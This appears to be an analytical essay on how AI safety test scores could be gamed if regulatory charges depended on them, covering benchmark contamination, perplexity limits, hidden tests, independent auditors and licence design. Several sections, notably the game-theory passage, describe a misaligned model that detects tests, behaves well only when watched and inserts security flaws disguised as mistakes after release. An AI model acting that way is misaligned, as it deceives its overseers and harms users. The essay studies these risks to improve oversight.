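Public tests also become less reliable over time. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software, and developers long used it to show off their coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models' training data had included some of the problems, which inflates scores. Many of the answer checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. A company whose fee depended on such a test could fairly complain about the faulty checks while benefiting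 from having trained on some of the problems.

The way an evaluator runs a test can matter as much as the model. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The test's organisers verified the run, which used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up the same model scored 70.3%, below the 79% scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the choice of set-up decides which company is ahead. At 1 million dollars a point, the 29.7-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores would be worth almost 30 million dollars.

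The perfect score isn't necessarily misleading, because an adapted set-up may reveal ability that the standard one misses, and OpenAI's customers may be able to use a similar set-up. Both figures would be accurate, but in a capability evaluation that triggers duties, the developer would prefer to report the 70.3% and the regulator would want to see the 100%.

These three episodes involve tests of ability or popularity, on which companies want high scores for publicity. There is less evidence about how companies choose which safety scores to publish, partly because outsiders rarely see the results companies withhold.

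### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a basis for limits on AI development, and critics could predict how developers might get around the measure before anyone had adopted it. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this, and a lower figure means better prediction. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

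As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. A company close to a limit would therefore benefit from a higher loss, because its model would look less capable.

Perplexity doesn't depend on the later stages of training, so a company can't change it by tuning a finished model on a popular benchmark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes a commentator at the evaluation organisation METR, who thinks it is much better than counting computation, because much of the progress in AI comes from using computation more efficiently. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast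 how strong a model will be after its first stage of training.

Kaplan objects that a model can become much more capable afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a general capability index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
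| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The o1 model scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss, while GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points higher with a clearly lower loss. A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

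These companies used reinforcement learning because it made their models better. There was no limit for them to game. But the figures show how much a company could gain under a limit without changing its loss. Kaplan adds that the resulting shift towards reinforcement learning could be more dangerous.

A company could also change its reported loss. According to oaoage, Kaplan argues that loss depends partly on how a company arranges the training and formats the text used to measure it. The difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is only 0.028, so a format change that added 0.03 would hide the whole improvement. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' figures are falling, but not the figures themselves. A common limit would first need a common way of measuring.

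Ivanov's estimate for models with published weights is 52% of the leading models' pace. If that is roughly right, a limit on perplexity would also leave much progress untouched. The margin of error runs from 35% to 75%, and the estimate was about the same whether the sample text was computer code, web pages or a mixture. But those models were built when nobody was limiting perplexity. Under a limit, companies would move money and staff to the later stages of training, so the share could rise.

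The argument over gaming makes the two companies' disagreement look larger than it is. Pachocki's proposal already includes measurements besides loss. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and has offered to share data with OpenAI. If there were limits on several measures, a company would find it harder to stay under them all by adjusting one number. But some of Kaplan's measures are capability evaluations, and a company near a limit would again benefit from scoring poorly on them.

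### The missing experiment on money

No published experiment appears to have varied how much money an AI developer gains or loses by its safety score. Anthropic's researchers trained against the honeypots to repair a fault, and Google applied its penalty to its model's reasoning by mistake. The companies that chose among their leaderboard results wanted publicity. A regulatory charge could have a larger or smaller effect than that kind of commercial pressure.

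The effect of a charge could be larger because customers care more about what a model can do than about how it behaves in a simulated blackmail plot. A charge would put a price on safety results that currently earn a company little. It could also discourage checks like the separate audit through which Anthropic learned how narrow its first fix was.

The effect could be smaller under regulation, because a regulator can demand records, send inspectors and fine companies that lie, while a leaderboard can do little more than remove a model. These powers would work better against selective reporting, which leaves records of the unreported results, than against a model that has learned to recognise tests without its developer's knowledge.

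Economists could measure how financial incentives influenced German banks because, for a few years, only some of each bank's risk estimates affected its capital requirement. No AI developer has been in a similar position.

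## Which test designs would hold up once money depends on them

The evidence for the following safeguards comes from banking, computer simulations, game theory and an experiment with polluting factories in India. None of these safeguards blocks every kind of gaming, so a regulator that based charges on scores would probably need several.

### A floor without a record of losses

An output floor works because the bank can't change the regulator's table. Mehta's proposed standard tables for autonomy and reach would serve the same purpose for AI, but Mehta hasn't written them or chosen a level for the floor.

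If the tables gave Model X, the imaginary model in Mehta's example, 0.80 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach, its standard risk figure would be 6 × 10^25. If the company's own estimate was 3.15 × 10^25, a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure, the level used for banks, would raise it to 4.35 × 10^25. That is still below 5 × 10^25, where the strictest tier begins. The floor would have to be about 83% to put Model X in that tier.

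If the company had to publish both figures, as Mehta wants, outsiders could ask why its own figure was about half the standard one. An auditor would still have to find out which figure was right, because the company may know something about its model that the tables leave out.

AI's short history is only a limited problem for these tables. Without waiting for a disaster, an evaluator can check whether a model may run code, spend money or use the internet, and a model with more of those permissions can do more damage. A record of losses would mainly help to set the scale. Bank supervisors can compare defaults among loans weighted at 50% and 100%, but nobody can make that comparison for models rated 0.4 and 0.8 for autonomy.

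A standard figure for behaviour is harder to find, since a list of permissions doesn't show how a model will use them. One possibility is to weight test failures by how common each kind of request is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the share of harmful requests in each category that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests appear in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A 1% failure rate means one failure in every 2,000 conversations if the category makes up 5% of them, and one in a million if it makes up 0.01%.

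A developer can't change those weights by tuning its model. But the weights ignore severity, so requests for help with a nerve agent, which are presumably very rare, would hardly count. The regulator would have to add a second weight for severity and guess its value for catastrophes.

The regulator could also set a minimum charge that depends only on the model's permissions. Under a sliding charge of 100 million dollars × (1 − score / 100), a developer with a score of 60 pays 40 million. If 40 million is also the minimum for any model with broad access to a company's systems, raising the score from 60 to 95 saves nothing, even if the improvement comes from real safety work. The minimum limits gaming by making the score matter less. The developer could still reduce its costs by taking permissions away from the model, which is a real precaution and easy to verify.

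### Questions the developer hasn't seen

Held-out tests are the obvious defence against developers deliberately training on the questions, and they also prevent accidental training. Kovařík and colleagues point out that developers train models on much of the internet, so a published test can end up in the training data unintentionally.

Making tests private had mixed results in the simulated AI market that Dave and colleagues built. They compared a market in which all 13 tests were public with one in which all 13 were private. For each test, they measured the gap between its published scores and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it best matched. In one set of runs, language models played the companies' strategy teams, the investors and the regulator. Making the tests private shrank the gap on 10 tests but widened it in all ten runs on the other three, which covered following instructions,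 clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When simple fixed rules replaced the language models, making the tests private shrank the gap on 9 of the 13.

The gap widened because the private questions weighted abilities somewhat differently from the public ones. Medical knowledge counted for 65% of the clinical test's score, but developers in the simulation had put more effort into reasoning because the 13 tests together rewarded it more. Suppose reasoning makes up the other 35% of the clinical test, and a model scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.6 on knowledge. Its public score is 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.67. If the private questions happen to weight the two abilities equally, its private score is 0.70, although the model is no better at medicine.

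A hidden safety test could go wrong in the same way. If more of its questions were simple harmful requests, which most models already refuse, every developer's score would rise. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because they couldn't see the questions.

The simulation gives weaker evidence on whether hidden questions deter gaming. It combines memorised answers with other reasons why public and private questions might reward different abilities. When the private questions rewarded exactly the same mix of abilities as the public ones, secrecy had no consistent effect. In the runs with fixed rules, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, and hardly any came from developers changing how they invested. The count of 10 out of 13 also depends on whose satisfaction is counted. If only the customers who care most about safety are included, the result reverses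 for four of the 13 tests.

A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing how much each ability counts toward the score and keeping only the questions secret. It should also be selective about what it charges for. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* found that safety tests measured what they were supposed to for concrete harms, but often didn't for harms that depend on social norms or context.

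A developer that runs the model on its own servers during the test can record the hidden questions, so the regulator would need new questions each time or a copy of the model to test on its own machines. The regulator would also have to limit each developer to one submission, so that nobody could submit many versions and benefit from a lucky score. Even when the questions are new, a model can detect that it is being tested.

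### Tests that look like real use

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what would happen if a model couldn't recognise tests. A company runs a coding model through 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes code with a deliberate security flaw. Customers then use it 10,000 times. A misaligned model wants to insert as many flaws as possible in real use, but can't tell real use from a test, so it has to choose one probability *p* of inserting a flaw each time. It maximises

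(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000 × p.

The first part is the chance of passing every test, and the rest is the expected number of flaws the model inserts after release. The best choice is p = 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The model then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it inserts about 10 flaws in 10,000 uses. A model that could recognise every test could insert 10,000 flaws.

Running more tests would reduce the damage without making the company more likely to catch the model. With 10,000 tests, the model would lower *p* to about 0.01%. It would still have a 37% chance of passing, but it would insert only about one flaw after release, doing a tenth of the damage.

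The model in this example gains nothing from real use unless it inserts a flaw. If it also valued ordinary work slightly, it would have more to lose from failing a test. By the paper's formula, a model that values an honest piece of work a thousandth as much as a successful flaw does best by never inserting one. The tests would then find no flaws because there would be none, as long as the model couldn't tell when it was safe to misbehave.

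That condition is very hard to meet. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a model that usually can't distinguish tests from real use, but sometimes encounters a clue that could only appear in real use. Suppose such clues appear in 1% of real uses and never in tests. The model's best strategy is to behave well until a clue appears. It passes every test, however many the company runs, and then inserts about 100 flaws, ten times as many as in the case without clues.

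Clues that appear only in tests do less harm than clues that appear only in real use. If half the tests contain a clue that real use never does, the model behaves well in those tests but still takes risks in the others. The effect is the same as running 500 tests instead of 1,000, so a model that passes inserts about 20 flaws. Evaluators should therefore worry most about features of real use that they can't fake in tests. They could also make real use more like the tests by limiting it to the kinds of input the tests cover.

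All of this assumes that the evaluator notices every flaw. But a model could choose flaws that look like honest mistakes, and more realistic tests wouldn't reveal those.

OpenAI researchers describe a fairly cheap way to make tests realistic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took the openings of real conversations with earlier models, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. According to their summary, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, these conversations were much closer to real traffic than traditional tests were on measures of evaluation awareness.

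A test like this also makes tuning less harmful. If a developer tunes its model to behave well in a random sample of real conversations, its customers get most of the benefit, except for failures too rare to appear in the sample. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers used about 1.3 million conversations for four models. Even if a developer replayed all of them through a single model, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only a 12% chance of appearing. Replaying one reply at a time also suits chatbots better than AI agents, whose worst failures can take many steps.

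### Auditors that the factory didn't choose

Realistic questions are of little use if the evaluator has a reason to score generously. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories.

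The factories had been paying about 24,000 rupees, or roughly 480 dollars, for an audit. This was well below the estimated cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing them. The researchers randomly chose about half the factories, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid those auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose figures were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

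The table shows the results for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, in the last round of audits.

| | Factory chose the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, while the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reform reduced this to about 5%.

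Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories in the reformed system. The new incentives led the same firms to report more honestly, so the regulator didn't need to find more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was clear for water pollution but not for air. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so a factory slightly above it had little reason to clean up even after its auditor started reporting truthfully.

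Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying for accuracy, which suggests those payments helped, but they didn't assign the payments at random. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, higher pay without rechecks would leave auditors free to take the money and keep inventing figures.

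*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. (Its four authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the field.) Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but couldn't pick a replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto.

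This would be a large change from current practice. California's new law lets developers choose their assessors. Illinois will require large developers to get annual independent audits from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues compare a market in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

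Under a test design that holds up, evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of the result or how many faults they found. They could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a developer could pass by withholding the information that would have revealed a problem.

Independent evaluators prevent false reports, selective reporting and lenient grading, but they don't stop a developer from tuning its model to the test. Even an honest evaluator will then report an inflated score. In Gujarat, the engineers who repeated an audit measured the pollution itself. An AI evaluator who repeats a safety test only measures the score again, so if the first score was misleading, the second will be too. The second evaluator should therefore use a different test of the same behaviour, like the separate audit that showed Anthropic how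 narrow its first fix was. But when two different tests disagree, it isn't obvious which evaluator was inaccurate, so it would be harder to pay evaluators for accuracy.

A regulator could get around this by occasionally giving evaluators a model in which it had planted a fault. It would know the right answer, so it could reward the evaluators who found the fault. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests in evaluators' routine work where possible, so that evaluators don't know which cases are real.

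There are also few qualified AI evaluators to choose from. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in the Gujarat experiment each year, and more volunteered than it needed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that the pool of qualified AI auditors could become too small if it excludes every expert with ties to a developer. The paper recommends a public register of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. With only a handful of qualified evaluators, a developer would also meet the same ones repeatedly under random assignment and could learn their methods.

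### Checking scores against later incidents

If AI developers had to turn their safety scores into forecasts, a regulator could check those forecasts much as supervisors check banks' trading forecasts. Test scores alone don't work as forecasts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, so some of the harm became visible only in use.

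Researchers can forecast a new model's rate of misbehaviour directly from OpenAI's replayed conversations by counting how often it misbehaves in them. For GPT-5.4, they recorded their predictions before seeing any data from real use. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A forecast based on deliberately difficult prompts did little better than chance, at 54%.

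This is encouraging, but a charge would depend on how often a model misbehaves, which is harder to predict than the direction of a change. OpenAI also had no money at stake. A developer that did could choose which old conversations to replay, or define misbehaviour narrowly. After release, it would still hold the records the regulator needed to check the forecast.

A regulator can easily check a developer's predictions about common failures. If the developer predicts one failure in every 10,000 conversations, a regulator who examines a million random conversations should find about 100. If the true rate is twice as high, the regulator will find about 200, which is far too many to be due to chance.

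The developer also needs a reason not to understate its forecast. Suppose it pays 1 million dollars for each failure it forecasts per million conversations. If it expects 100 failures but forecasts 60, it saves 40 million dollars. If the regulator checks one developer in four, the fine has to be more than 4 million dollars for each failure above the forecast, because a smaller fine would cost the developer less on average than the 40 million it saved. The regulator would also have to allow for failures the developer honestly didn't foresee, since customers may use a new model in ways that nobody used the old one.

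Comparing a developer's forecast of failures with the failures that occur after release can expose test-tuning and evaluation awareness, provided the failures are frequent. If a model behaves well only during tests, the forecast will be too low and the regulator will see the difference. The comparison fails if the developer can hide incidents or if nobody recognises them. It also can't test a forecast of catastrophe. A regulator could trust a developer's estimates for rare disasters because its estimates for common failures had been accurate, but there is no evidence yet that accuracy on common failures predicts accuracy on rare disasters.

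### When two failing models make one that passes

Even an honest test of real behaviour can't support every rule a regulator might want. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can deter every developer whose service breaks a rule while keeping all those whose services meet it. In their set-up, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence. The test results then determine how much the developer may earn, up to a cap. The regulator wants developers whose services break the rule to expect to earn less than the fee, so that they stay out, and developers whose services meet it to expect to earn more.

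One of their licences works like a bet. Suppose a model must answer more than 60% of questions correctly. The developer's allowance starts at the amount of the fee. Each correct answer multiplies it by 1.2, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.7. For a model that is right exactly 60% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1,

so the developer breaks even on average. A model that is right 80% of the time has an average multiplier of 1.1, which after 20 questions gives an average of 6.7 times the fee, ignoring the cap. A model that is right half the time ends up with an average of about 36% of the fee. A developer that knows its model is bad has no reason to play.

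Singh and colleagues tried a related licence, with a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, on two image classifiers that identify birds. The developer of the model that often relied on the picture's background never recovered its fee, while the developer of the sounder model reached the cap.

Their theorem is that licences can separate the two groups perfectly only if the set of non-compliant services is closed and convex. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so a service exactly on the pass mark fails. "Convex" means any mix of two failing services also fails.

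Many sensible rules don't meet the second condition. Suppose a regulator requires a score above 0.6 on each of two tasks. Model A scores 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the second, and model B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Both fail. But if a developer sends each customer's request to one of the two at random, the service scores

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

on the first task and the same on the second, so it passes. Neither model has improved.

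No licence can avoid this, because the mixed service's expected earnings are the average of A's and B's. If the fee is 15 and the mixed service's expected earnings are 16, then A or B must have expected earnings of at least 16 under the same licence, so a failing model can enter the market at a profit. If the regulator changes the licences to keep out both A and B, it also keeps out the mixed service, even though that service meets the rule.

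The mixture isn't always a cheat. If the scores measure how often customers get a correct answer, customers do get one 70% of the time on both tasks. The mixture is more worrying if the scores measure how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, because someone who sends the same request five times has a 97% chance of reaching the weaker model at least once.

Mixing could also reduce a sliding charge. If a developer pays $100 million × (1 − the model's lowest score), the charge is $50 million for either model A or model B alone, but $30 million for the mixture. Basing the charge on the average of the two scores would remove this advantage, because the charge would then be $30 million for all three.

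The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- the regulator can see how the service behaves but can't inspect the models behind it;
- the test results reflect the behaviour that customers will get;
- developers know how good their services are, and enter only if they expect to earn more than the fee;
- one developer's result doesn't affect another's.

If the first assumption is false, a regulator with access to the models could easily fix the problem by requiring each one to pass separately. The second assumption is the most doubtful for AI. If a model recognises tests, the regulator is paying for good behaviour in tests, and no choice of licences will correct that.

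A regulator that can't inspect the models can still close the gap by failing every service whose scores a mix of failing models could produce. In the example, a developer could mix a model that scores 1.0 and 0.6 with one that scores 0.6 and 1.0. To rule out all such mixes, the regulator has to require the two scores to add up to more than 1.6. An honest developer whose single model scores 0.75 on both tasks meets the original rule but fails the stricter one. If every combination of scores is equally likely, the stricter rule excludes half of the services that met the original.

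This drawback grows with the number of tests. A model with the same score on every task would need 0.8 instead of 0.6 to pass with two tasks, and 0.92 with five. A regulator that licensed AI systems only if they passed five separate thresholds would therefore have to either allow such mixtures or reject many systems that meet all five.

Singh and colleagues suggest replacing separate pass marks with a weighted average, which satisfies the theorem. If the average must exceed 0.7, the even mixture of A and B no longer passes. But a model that scores 0.95 on the first task and 0.5 on the second passes with an average of 0.725, although it would have failed under separate pass marks.
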